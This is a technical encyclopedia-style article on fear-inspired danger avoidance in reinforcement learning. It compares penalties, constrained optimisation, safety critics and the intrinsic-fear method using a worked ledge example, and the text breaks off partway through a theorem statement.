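# Fear-inspired danger avoidance in reinforcement learning

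## Agents, catastrophes and where fear can act

Fear-inspired danger avoidance is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. An agent can crash harmlessly in a simulator, but a crash on a road or in a factory may destroy an expensive robot or kill someone. Some researchers have therefore given agents a component modelled on animal fear. This component may be a predictor of imminent catastrophe, an urge to withdraw, a fixed reflex, an inborn aversion, or a fear picked up from others. Engineers already had simpler tools, chiefly the penalty (a negative amount added to the reward when something unwanted happens) and the constraint (a limit on expected harm). The main questions are therefore whether a fear component can spare an agent from having to learn about danger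 only through disasters, and whether it does anything that a penalty or a constraint does not.

### States, rewards and returns

At each step, an agent observes a state, such as its position or the picture on a screen, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. This setup is called a Markov decision process if the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action.

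Many tasks come in episodes, such as single games. An episode ends at a terminal state, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines as a state that leads only back to itself, with zero reward. This convention is harmless for a finished board game but more awkward for death, because a destroyed agent receives zero reward from then on, just like an agent that has reached its goal.

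The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, usually with later rewards scaled down:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. *Reinforcement Learning* also interprets discounting as assuming that the interaction ends at the next step with probability 1 − γ. A discounting agent thus accounts for sudden death in a limited way, since it assumes the same risk everywhere, whether in the middle of a field or at the edge of a cliff.

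The value of a state, V, is the expected return from that state onward. Q is the expected return from taking a particular action in that state.

### The ledge

A small invented task shows what these definitions imply. An agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal, and each move subtracts 1. Nothing is discounted (γ = 1). The short route takes 4 moves, from the start through the approach, ledge and far side to the goal. The third move, from the ledge to the far side, ends in a fall with probability 0.1. A fall ends the episode without feedback, so the agent loses 1 for each of its three moves but receives no penalty for falling. The long route takes 8 moves, all of them safe.

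| Route and outcome | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Short, reaches the goal | 0.9 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Short, falls | 0.1 | −3 |
| Long, reaches the goal | 1 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

The expected return of the short route is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−3) = 5.1, against 2 for the long one, so an agent that maximises expected reward always takes the short route and falls on about one trip in ten. If the probability of a fall is p, the short route's expected return is 6 − 9p, which is above 2 as long as p is less than 4/9. The agent would therefore still take the short route if it fell on two trips in five.

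Working backwards from the goal gives the value of each state on the short route. The far side is worth 10 − 1 = 9, the ledge 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1, the approach 6.1 and the start 5.1. The values rise as the agent nears the drop. The risk lowers the ledge's value from the 8 it would have if the crossing were safe, but 7.1 is an average over the possible outcomes, and nobody could tell from it alone that the state is dangerous.

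The ledge resembles the well-known cliff-walking task in Sutton and Barto's textbook. R Documentation's *Cliff_walking* describes a version in which the agent crosses a 4-by-12 grid, with a penalty of 1 for each move and 100 for a fall, which also returns it to the start. A fall from the ledge brings neither a large penalty nor another try within the same episode.

### Learning the values

No one tells the agent that the probability is 0.1. Q-learning, the algorithm on which much of the later work builds, estimates Q from experience. After an action *a* in state *s* has brought reward *r* and new state *s′*, the algorithm forms a target,

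$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

and compares it with the current estimate. The difference, y − Q(s, a), is the prediction error, and the algorithm moves the estimate by a small fraction of it. If *s′* is terminal, the target is just *r*.

Suppose the estimates on the short route are already correct. A safe crossing from the ledge produces a target of −1 + 9 = 8, which is 0.9 above the estimate of 7.1. A fall produces a target of −1, which is 8.1 below it. Nine safe crossings raise the estimate by as much as one fall lowers it, so on average it stays the same. A fall lowers the target only by removing the rewards that would have followed. The agent has to fall to learn about this loss, so an agent that had always crossed safely would value the step at 8.

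Exploration also causes falls. An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never find a better one, so a common rule (ε-greedy) makes it act at random with a small probability ε. The rule applies the same ε everywhere, even near a drop, where a random action can make the agent fall.

A table with one number for each state and action is enough for the ledge. A video game has far too many possible screens for a table, so a neural network has to estimate Q instead. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) presented deep Q-learning, in which a network takes in the game's images and learns from past transitions drawn at random from a store. The network is called a deep Q-network, or DQN, and the store is its replay buffer. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) credits experience replay to a 1992 paper by Lin and gives two reasons for using it. Mixing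 older and newer experience breaks the correlation between successive steps, and a rare experience can be used for more than one update.

A competent agent has few disasters, but they are the experiences that matter most here. If the buffer holds only recent experience, the old disasters eventually drop out of it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) observe in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that the network then stops discouraging the actions that led to them, an example of catastrophic forgetting.

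### Catastrophes and danger states

A catastrophe is a state that a good policy should rarely or never enter, such as a crash or the agent's destruction. This definition relies on someone's prior knowledge of which states count, though Lipton and colleagues require only that the designer can recognise a catastrophe after it has happened.

A state is a danger state if its distance to a catastrophe, meaning the smallest number of transitions needed to reach it, is below a chosen threshold. Lipton and colleagues concede that this definition would be meaningless if any state could follow any other, but physical environments don't work that way. A parked car, for example, is not under water a second later. In the invented task, the catastrophe is the fall. The ledge is at distance 1, the approach at 2 and the start at 3. A threshold of 2 includes only the ledge, and a threshold of 3 adds the approach.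 Any higher threshold also includes the start, which makes the label much less useful because every episode begins there.

Their formal definition also requires that the optimal policy rarely visits the danger states. The ledge doesn't meet this condition, because the policy that maximises reward goes through the danger state in every episode. When the most rewarding route already avoids danger, a fear signal only has to help the agent find that route and retain what it has learned about the danger. On the ledge, the signal must make the agent give up the most rewarding route, which lowers its reward by 5.1 − 2 = 3.1 points per episode. The reward doesn't determine whether avoiding one fall in ten justifies that loss, so the designer has to decide.

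### Pavlovian learning and the amygdala

Psychologists distinguish two ways in which animals learn about good and bad outcomes. In instrumental learning, an animal learns what its actions lead to. In Pavlovian learning, it learns which states or cues predict an outcome, and it responds to them in a fixed way, with approach for rewards and withdrawal for punishments. *Pavlovian impatience* gives the example of a person who may have learned to decline a drink so as to be well rested tomorrow, but for whom the sight of it can be enough to prompt a sip. The standard example for threats is the retreat from a predator, which *Reward and avoidance learning in the context of aversive environments* describes as hard-wired. Because the two systems can agree or conflict, *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* (Huys, Cools and colleagues, 2011) attributes both good and bad effects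 on behaviour to Pavlovian responses. At the ledge, an instrumental learner assigns stepping forward a value of 7.1, while a Pavlovian learner that associated the place with harm would back away regardless of that value.

Fear-inspired methods appeal to engineers because they record punishment separately from reward. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, point out that conventional learners merge the two into a single signal, so later gains can make up for early losses. But if an early loss is fatal, the agent can't make any later gains.

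The amygdala, which lies deep in both hemispheres, is the brain structure most closely tied to fear. Considerable evidence also links it to learning about rewards, as *Evidence for Model-based Computations in the Human Amygdala during Pavlovian Conditioning* notes. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (Woo, Costa and colleagues, 2025), whose findings Dartmouth College publicised in 2026, suggests that it also arbitrates between learning strategies. The study reanalysed choices that male monkeys had made between two images to earn juice. In some blocks of 80 trials the chance of reward depended on the image, and in others on its side of the screen. The monkeys could not know in advance which rule applied. In the researchers' fitted models, healthy monkeys shifted faster towards the strategy that suited the block than away from it, while the four monkeys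 with amygdala lesions showed no significant difference between the two rates. The monkeys with lesions also initially leaned more towards learning by action. Their starting weight on learning by image was 0.18, against 0.37 in the healthy monkeys.

Dartmouth's *The Brain’s Primitive ‘Fear Center’ Is Actually a Sophisticated Mediator* states the result more strongly than the paper does. Woo and colleagues found that arbitration continued in the lesioned monkeys and concluded that it does not require the amygdala, which instead sets or retains the initial balance between strategies. Their experiment also involved no threat, so it provides little evidence about fear, and Woo told Dartmouth, "We’re not saying the amygdala isn’t about fear." The study is at most suggestive for the design of artificial agents. It supports the general idea that brains weigh several learning systems against one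 another and revise the weights, as some fear-inspired agents do, but the systems in the monkey study were not Pavlovian fear and instrumental choice.

### Four places where fear can enter

However fear works in animals, an engineer has to decide which quantity in the agent a fear signal will change. There are four candidates, and the agent on the ledge behaves quite differently depending on which one is changed.

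One place fear can act is the reward. Lipton and colleagues subtract a fear score from the Q-learning target, which has the same effect as lowering the reward for entering a frightening state. A penalty for reaching the ledge lowers the value of the move that leads there, and Q-learning carries the reduction back through earlier moves to the start. If the penalty is large enough, the agent takes the long route from the outset. However, the agent is then maximising something other than the original reward.

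Fear can also act on the choice between actions. In the model of Mahajan and colleagues, a Pavlovian system adds a tendency to withdraw, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets how much that tendency counts relative to the instrumental values. The reward doesn't change, and the weight can fall as the agent gains experience without erasing the fear. The bias still affects the values indirectly, because an agent that avoids a place gets little experience of it. This system would have nothing to learn from on the ledge, because it learns fear from painful states that the agent survives, and a fall there produces no pain signal.

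An override acts later still, after the policy has chosen an action. A fixed rule checks for a trigger condition and, if it holds, substitutes another action. A rule against stepping forward at the ledge would prevent every fall from the first episode on, however badly the policy had learned. But the designer must know in advance where the ledge is or what one looks like. And unless the learning algorithm takes the override into account, the policy may keep favouring the step that the rule blocks.

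Finally, fear can be built into the agent's initial values. If Q for stepping off the ledge starts at −20, an agent that takes the highest-valued action will turn back there without ever having fallen. This aversion lasts unless random exploration leads the agent to try crossing. Nine attempts in ten succeed, and each success raises the estimate. After enough crossings it reaches 7.1, and the agent has lost its initial fear even though the ledge is as dangerous as before.

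These four places do not include fear learned from other agents, because that is a source of information about danger, which a designer could use at any of them. Whether an agent can avoid learning by disaster depends as much on the source as on the place. A fear score trained on the agent's own catastrophes requires some to happen first, wherever the score is then used. A reflex or an inborn aversion requires none from the agent, but the knowledge in it must come from a designer or from ancestors, not all of which survived.

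## Penalties and constraints

A fear module has to improve on two standard tools, penalties and constraints. A penalty is simpler because the designer only has to choose its size, k, and can leave the learning algorithm unchanged.

### A fixed penalty

In the ledge example, if a trip ends in a fall, a penalty of k lowers its return from −3 to −3 − k. One in ten trips on the short route ends in a fall, so that route's expected return becomes 5.1 − 0.1k, while the long route's stays at 2. The agent switches to the long route only when k exceeds 3.1/0.1 = 31.

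| Penalty for a fall | Always short | Half the trips each way | Always long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 3.55 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 2.55 | 2 |
| 31 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 1.1 | 1.55 | 2 |

An agent with a penalty of 30 falls as often as an agent with no penalty, while an agent with a penalty of 32 never falls. Whatever the penalty, dividing trips between the two routes never does better than always taking the better route.

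The threshold also depends on the probability of a fall, p. It equals (4 − 9p)/p, which is 391 when one crossing in a hundred ends in a fall. Rarer disasters therefore need larger penalties, and a designer who doesn't know p can't calculate how large. In practice, people try several values. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) reports fixed penalties tuned separately for six simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. The best values ranged from 20 to 3,000, though some of that spread must come from differences in the scale of the rewards.

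A penalty also has no effect until the agent has a disaster, though the agent then learns much more from each one. With k = 40, a fall produces a Q-learning target of −41 instead of −1.

### A limit on expected harm

Instead of putting a price on a fall, the designer can say how many falls are acceptable. The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, for which researchers usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. It adds two things to an ordinary decision process: a cost function, which records harm separately from reward, and a limit d. The problem is then

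$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where J_r is the expected return of policy π and J_c its expected total cost. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, describe this as the most widely adopted formulation in safe reinforcement learning. Its attraction, they argue, is that a penalty leaves the designer to balance performance against safety, whereas a constraint lets the agent find the balance itself.

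Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, so that J_c is the probability of falling on a trip, and let the limit d be 0.05. An agent that takes the short route on a fraction x of its trips falls with probability 0.1x and earns 2 + 3.1x on average. The limit allows x to rise to 0.5, so the best policy chooses between the two routes with equal probability at the start of each trip. Its average return is 3.55, which is 1.55 more than the agent would earn by always taking the long route. Always taking the short route would break the limit.

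Random choice of this kind is typical under a constraint. An ordinary decision process always has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, but *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) cites Altman for the result that optimal policies under a constraint are in general random.

The limit d applies to the average over many trips, so an agent that respects a 5% limit on falls may still fall on its first trip. If a fall could destroy the only robot, the designer needs to set d at or near zero.

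### How the multiplier rises and falls

Most algorithms for constrained problems turn the limit back into a price, but one that they adjust during training. They use the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi, \mu) = J_r(\pi) - \mu\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

in which μ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier (many papers write it as λ). The policy tries to make L large, and the multiplier moves in the direction that makes L small. Training repeats three steps:

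1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its return and cost.
2. Change the policy to increase return minus μ times cost.
3. Replace μ with μ + η(J_c − d), or with zero if that number is negative. The step size η sets how fast the price moves.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty weight for violations, which rises while cost is above the limit and can fall once the policy has become cautious.

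In the ledge example, suppose the penalty per fall starts at 0, η is 40, and each batch has 100 trips. Suppose also that the agent always takes the better route at the current penalty and that falls occur exactly as often as expected. In the first batch, the agent takes the short route and falls ten times. This rate exceeds the limit by 0.05, so the penalty rises by 40 × 0.05 = 2. It rises by 2 after each batch until it reaches 32. By then the agent has made 1,600 trips and fallen 160 times, twice as often as the limit allows. The long route is now better, so the next batch has no falls, the penalty drops to 30, and the agent returns to the short route. From then on, batches with ten falls alternate with batches with none. The fall rate over these later batches averages the permitted 5%, but every second batch exceeds the limit.

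The method therefore permits violations during learning because the penalty starts too low, rises only after harm has happened, and then swings around the right value. A larger η shortens the initial rise. At η = 400, the penalty passes 31 after two batches and 20 falls, but it then swings between 20 and 40. Starting the penalty at 32 would avoid the initial rise, but the designer would have to know the risk beforehand to choose that number. The agent in this example also has an unrealistic advantage because it knows the value of both routes from the start.

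No fixed penalty can replace the constraint, because even the correct penalty doesn't determine which mixture of the two routes the agent should choose. At a penalty of exactly 31, every mixture has a penalised return of 2, so always taking the short route scores as well as choosing by coin toss. Adding the constant μd = 31 × 0.05 = 1.55 gives L = 3.55, the return of the best policy that respects the limit, so 31 is the correct penalty. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a smaller example, in which one action earns nothing and the other earns 1 but leads to failure. At the correct penalty of 10, every probability of choosing the second action is equally good, although only 0.1 is optimal under the constraint. They conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. Their argument also applies to adaptive penalties, since a multiplier that settles on the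 right value doesn't guarantee a policy within the limit.

Most practical versions have trouble settling at all. PPO-Lagrangian, a popular one, adds the multiplier to PPO, a standard algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. It needs little extra code, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that this kind of training can oscillate. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the multiplier reacting late. It penalises too little and then too much, so the policy alternates between violations and excessive caution. The paper proposes adding a quadratic penalty that responds immediately. Other methods borrow from control engineering. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020 adjusting the multiplier according to the current excess and its rate of change as well as the accumulated excess. *Enhance the Safety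 in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises this approach with a controller that also estimates disturbances, and reports less oscillation in simulation.

An adaptive penalty multiplier doesn't always outperform a fixed one. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two on the same trained network, with the fixed value chosen on training tasks. In the PointGoal navigation task, the adaptive multiplier gave a higher return and a lower cost, with the same rate of violations. With the simulated Ant robot, it raised the return by 12.0 but also raised the cost.

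### When a large penalty is enough

If the designer will accept no risk at all, a fixed penalty does much better. Massiani and colleagues start from the set of states in which failure is still avoidable, known as the viability kernel. A car heading for a wall leaves the kernel when its brakes can no longer stop it in time, which happens before the crash. The authors prove that there is a finite penalty k* such that, for every larger penalty, all policies that are optimal for the penalised problem avoid failure for ever and also earn as much reward as any safe policy can. In discrete time, the following value is large enough:

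$$k^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

Here T is the longest time that an agent can take to fail once it can no longer avoid failure, and R_U is the highest reward it can collect per step during that time. V_min is the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy. R_out is the highest reward for an action that doesn't keep the agent viable, and R_in is the lowest reward for one that does. The penalty has to outweigh whatever the agent could gain by heading for failure instead of staying safe. The factor 1/γ^T compensates for discounting the penalty over T steps. For a failure 15 steps away, this factor is 1.16 at γ = 0.99 but about 2,100 at γ = 0.6, so an agent that discounts heavily may need a very large penalty.

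The penalty needed also depends on the rewards. In one of the paper's simulations, a satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When it received a reward only for being at rest at the target position, any positive penalty was enough. When it received a reward of 1 anywhere near the target distance, at any speed, the penalty had to be 111.

The theorem requires a viable start, bounded rewards, deterministic dynamics, and an upper limit on how long a doomed agent can take to fail. The ledge isn't deterministic, so the theorem doesn't cover it, although a penalty above 31 works there because the long route is certain to be safe. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to uncertain environments where the agent can guarantee its safety, and expect penalties to harm performance where it can't. They leave open whether the result holds when a neural network approximates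 the values. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) examines algorithms that also reward the agent for keeping its actions random, as many modern ones do. With these algorithms, a large enough penalty makes the probability of failure as low as the designer likes, but doesn't guarantee that it is zero.

The theorem describes only the policy at the end of learning. Massiani and colleagues say that they do not address safety during learning, so the agent may fail any number of times before it reaches the policy that never fails.

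One of their practical suggestions is to penalise the earliest state from which failure is inevitable, rather than the failure itself, because discounting weakens a distant penalty. This resembles a fear of danger states. It doesn't justify penalising the ledge, since the agent can still turn back and failure is not inevitable there. A penalty on the ledge also affects agents that would have crossed safely.

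### Safety critics

Both approaches so far register harm when it occurs. A safety critic predicts it. The critic is a second value function, trained in the same way as Q but on harm instead of reward:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c(s) + \big(1 - c(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

The indicator c(s) is 1 if *s* is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. With γ_risk = 1, the critic estimates the probability that the agent will eventually fail if it takes action *a* and then follows its policy. With a smaller γ_risk, distant failures count for less. For an agent that takes the short route, γ_risk = 0.8 gives a risk of 0.051 at the start, 0.064 at the approach and 0.08 at the ledge. These numbers reflect only the danger, unlike the ordinary values along this path, so fear-inspired methods are not the only ones that keep a separate record of harm.

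A critic needs examples of catastrophes to learn from, and three designs from 2020 differ mainly in where they get them. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) let the agent fail first in a setting where failure does little damage, such as a simulator or an easier version of the task. The agent then moves to the real task with its critic already trained. It samples several actions, discards those whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If all of them exceed the threshold, it takes the least risky one.

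In simulation, a four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, and a standard agent without the critic fell about three times as often. In another task, which closely resembles the ledge, the agent can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round. It used the bridge with a risk threshold of 0.2 and went round with a threshold of 0.05. A threshold of 0.05 differs from a 5% constraint, under which the ledge agent would cross on half its trips, for a return of 3.55. The filter judges each action separately, so at that threshold it would block a step with a 10% risk every time, and the return would be 2.

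The method is guaranteed to learn safely under four assumptions: the critic is accurate, practice has covered every state and action the agent will meet later, a safe action always exists, and any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues state that their experiments do not rely on these assumptions.

Thananjeyan and colleagues instead caused violations deliberately to collect training data. For their navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. One such dataset had 8,000 transitions, 455 of them with violations. For a task in which a robot arm must pull out a block without toppling others, 363 of 20,000 transitions had violations. They used these data to train both the critic and a recovery policy, which is trained only to reduce risk. A separate task policy is trained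 to maximize reward, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the critic rates the task policy's proposed action as too risky.

With any override, the task policy may keep proposing the same blocked action forever. To prevent this, Thananjeyan and colleagues record each transition as if the proposed action had caused what followed. A proposed step off the ledge would then appear in the data as a step that led back to the approach and gained nothing. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

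The researchers scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation, and about 3 times better on a physical surgical robot, though with only three runs per method. The ratio counts only violations in online training, so the staged collisions don't lower it. The comparison with a fixed penalty was not quite even, because the penalised agent had no access to the staged data. The researchers included the penalty method anyway for its "surprising efficacy and simplicity". Most of Recovery RL's advantage seems to come from the staged data. In the block task, performance dropped sharply without pretraining, but much less when the critic and the recovery policy stopped learning online. In that task, 1,000 staged transitions, a twentieth of the full set, were enough for good results.

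*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to overestimate risk deliberately. The method needs a signal when the agent has failed, but no violations beforehand. An extra training term raises the critic's risk estimate for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data, so untried actions look dangerous. The agent redraws its action up to 100 times until the predicted risk is low enough. The method also uses a Lagrange multiplier to steer the policy itself.

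Across five simulated tasks, this reduced the rate of failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. One baseline used a fixed penalty, but only of 10, which is a weak test because the best penalty varies widely. Failures still occurred when the researchers set the permitted probability of failure to zero, because the critic is inaccurate early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent must fail a few times if it learns only from its own experience, with no signal except failure. In their theory, if the designer tightens the limit at a suitable rate, the total number of failures grows at most with the square root of the agent's experience.

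### Benchmarks, during training and after

OpenAI made such methods easier to compare in 2019 by releasing Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots navigate around hazards. It was originally meant to test whether agents could learn a task without sacrificing safety during training, according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), which tests a filter on unsafe actions in the benchmark's successor, Safety Gymnasium. Massiani and colleagues cite a finding from Safety Gym that penalty methods outperformed constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm that tries to respect the limit at every update. The penalties were probably adaptive, since Safety Gym also helped make PPO-Lagrangian a standard baseline.

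Recent comparisons focus more on the final policy. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps and usually with ten random seeds. These included a fixed penalty, PPO-Lagrangian, and a version of it with a more responsive multiplier. A method counted as safe if its final policy had an average cost below 25 per episode. No method was best across all tasks, and learning a safe policy from camera images instead of direct measurements remained largely unsolved.

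Tomilin and colleagues report violations during training separately, and the ledge example shows why these need their own measure. If training stops just after a batch on the long route, the agent's latest fall rate is zero, but it has fallen at least 160 times. *SB-TRPO* (2025) takes its costs from training, but only from the last 50 episodes, which leaves out the early violations. In its comparison on the harder Safety Gymnasium tasks, every baseline had a permitted cost of zero, but a method with a safety probability of only 50% could still count as having the best reward on a task.

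Final costs can also remain high after a large reduction. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) tested an agent that infers what to avoid from an expert's behaviour. On one Safety Gymnasium task, it cut the cost by 92% compared with an unconstrained agent, to 29.28 ± 8.41. On another, it cut the cost by 76%, to 70.11 ± 72.96, a spread larger than the average.

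## Intrinsic fear: predicting an imminent catastrophe

A penalty, a multiplier or a safety critic helps only if the agent retains what it has learned. In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argued that deep Q-networks often don't. While such a network keeps learning, it may periodically return to a catastrophe it had already learned to avoid. The authors named this problem after Sisyphus, who had to roll the same boulder uphill forever. Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates how close a state is to catastrophe, and subtracts its score from the Q-learning target. A 2018 revision added two theorems and two more Atari games.

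### How a network forgets a disaster

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a neural network trains on new data and loses something it had learned from old data. An agent that keeps its values in a table doesn't have this problem, because changing the entry for one state doesn't change the others. After a million safe trips, the table still holds the low value that the agent once learned for a fatal step. In a network, all states share the same weights, so an update that improves the estimate for one state can make the estimate for another worse.

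Lipton and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent trained on varied experience learns to avoid catastrophes. Its new experience then contains hardly any catastrophes, and training on that experience leads the agent to run into them again. Storing every past transition doesn't break the cycle, because the share of catastrophes in the data still shrinks. If an agent falls 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and never again, falls make up 1% of its stored experience at that point but only 0.01% after a million steps.

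The researchers designed a task called Adventure Seeker to show the effect. The agent stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right, and its position is a number between 0 and 1. Each turn it moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and receives a reward equal to its position. If it passes either end, it falls and the episode ends. A good policy only needs to go left above some threshold and right below it. An ordinary DQN quickly finds a policy close to this one, but with further training it swings between that policy and one that always goes right, over the edge. Its rate of falls settles at a constant level, however long training continues.

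In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found similar relapses with a different learning algorithm, A3C, and tested the cause more directly. They declared the bottom of the screen in the Atari game Pong a catastrophe zone. A human first blocked every attempt to enter it. The agent then played without this intervention, but with a penalty for entering that was larger than any return it could earn in an episode. It learned to stay out most of the time but kept entering at a low, steady rate.

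To find out why, Saunders and colleagues used an automatic blocker to stop another agent from entering the zone and counted its attempts. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it chose actions partly at random.

| Choice of actions | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

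Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. These results are good evidence that continued learning causes most of the relapses, and that a very large penalty doesn't prevent them.

The problem also appears in longer training runs. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, Ferguson and Law (2018) trained a simulated car to reach a target without hitting the boundaries or a moving adversary. The car still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps. They suspected forgetting but did not test for it as Saunders and colleagues had.

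### The algorithm

The designer has to supply a catastrophe detector, such as an impact sensor on a car. The algorithm then works out which states lead to catastrophe by looking back. It runs alongside an ordinary DQN with ε-greedy exploration, and each step of training has three parts:

1. If the agent has just entered a catastrophe, the algorithm stores the last few states before it in a danger buffer. The fear radius, k_r, sets how many. Earlier states from the same episode go into a safe buffer. If the episode was shorter than the fear radius, all its states go into the danger buffer.
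2. The Q-network trains on a batch from the usual replay buffer, but with a target that includes fear.
3. The fear model, F, trains on a separate batch. Half of it comes from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0.

F has the same architecture as the Q-network except for its output, a single number between 0 and 1. The target for the Q-network is

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

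where λ is the fear factor. If the move ends in a terminal catastrophe, the target is r − λ, as if F were 1. The fear factor starts at zero and grows in proportion to the number of steps, *t*, until it reaches full strength after k_λ steps:

$$\lambda_t = \min\left(\lambda, \frac{\lambda t}{k_\lambda}\right).$$

This gives the fear model time to learn before its scores have much effect on the values.

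Lipton and colleagues omit the discount factor γ from the target, although they include it when they introduce ordinary Q-learning. This is probably a slip, because an Adventure Seeker agent that never falls collects reward forever, and its value would be infinite without discounting.

The third part of the step protects against forgetting, because half of every fear batch consists of danger states, no matter how long ago the last catastrophe occurred. The Q-network can still drift back towards a bad policy, but moves into the danger zone then receive low targets. The agent has to revisit the edge of the danger zone to receive them, but it can turn back before another catastrophe occurs.

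### What the fear score measures

Lipton and colleagues describe F as the probability of a catastrophe within a small number of steps. But the training batches are half danger states and half safe states, a far larger share of danger than the agent encounters, so a fear model that fits them well overestimates the risk.

The ledge shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the agent has made ten trips, all by the short route, and fallen once. Let the fear radius be 1, so that only the last state before a fall counts as dangerous, and let every state of a successful trip count as safe. The danger buffer then contains the ledge once. The safe buffer contains the start and the approach from the trip that ended in a fall, and four states from each of the nine successful trips. That makes 38 entries, nine of them the ledge. Since each buffer supplies half the batch, a model that fits the data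 perfectly gives

$$F(\text{ledge}) = \frac{1}{1 + 9/38} \approx 0.81,$$

although the true risk is 0.1. In general, balanced sampling multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio of safe to dangerous examples. Here it turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 38 to 9. A designer who wanted a true probability could divide the odds by 38 again.

The error makes the agent abandon the short route at a lower λ. On every trip by that route, the agent receives a penalty of 0.81λ for stepping onto the ledge, and on one trip in ten it receives another λ for falling, so the average penalty is about 0.91λ. Without these penalties, the short route is worth 3.1 more than the long one, so the agent switches to the long route once λ exceeds 3.41, assuming that F is zero everywhere else. With the accurate score of 0.1, the average penalty would be only 0.2λ, and the agent would switch only once λ exceeded 15.5.

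The same calculation for safer ledges gives a more surprising result:

| Probability of a fall | F with balanced sampling | Fear factor needed | Fear factor needed if F were the true risk | Fixed penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 3.41 | 15.5 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 4.82 | 195.5 | 391 |
| 0.001 | 0.80 | 4.98 | 1,995.5 | 3,991 |

The fear score hardly changes when the ledge becomes a hundred times safer. It depends on how common the ledge is in the two buffers, and the ledge is always the last state before a fall and one of four states on a successful trip. A fear factor of 5 therefore makes the agent take the long route in all three cases. This helps a designer who doesn't know the risk, since the fixed penalty would have to be 31 in one case and almost 4,000 in another. But the agent avoids the ledge even when the risk is only one in a thousand, giving up about four points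 on every trip, or nearly 4,000 points for each fall it avoids.

The result depends on which states go into the safe buffer. In the 2016 description, states enter it only after an episode has ended in a catastrophe, so successful crossings add nothing to it. The ledge would then appear only in the danger buffer and have a score of 1, whatever the risk. At a risk of 0.1, a fear factor above 2.82 would be enough to change the route.

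If successful trips do count, the agent's fear of the ledge grows while it stays away. Suppose the agent takes the long route for 90 trips after its first ten. The safe buffer gains 720 entries, none of them the ledge, and the ledge's score rises from 0.81 to 0.99. The danger isn't forgotten, but if someone built a railing along the ledge, only an occasional random move would take the agent back to discover that the danger had gone.

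### What the theorems guarantee

The 2018 revision gives two guarantees, both about how much reward fear can cost. The first assumes that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, that the fear model makes no errors, and that some optimal policy for the original task visits the danger zone with probability at most ε. Let η(π) be the average reward per step under policy π, let π* be that optimal policy, and let π_F be the best policy once fear lowers the reward. Then

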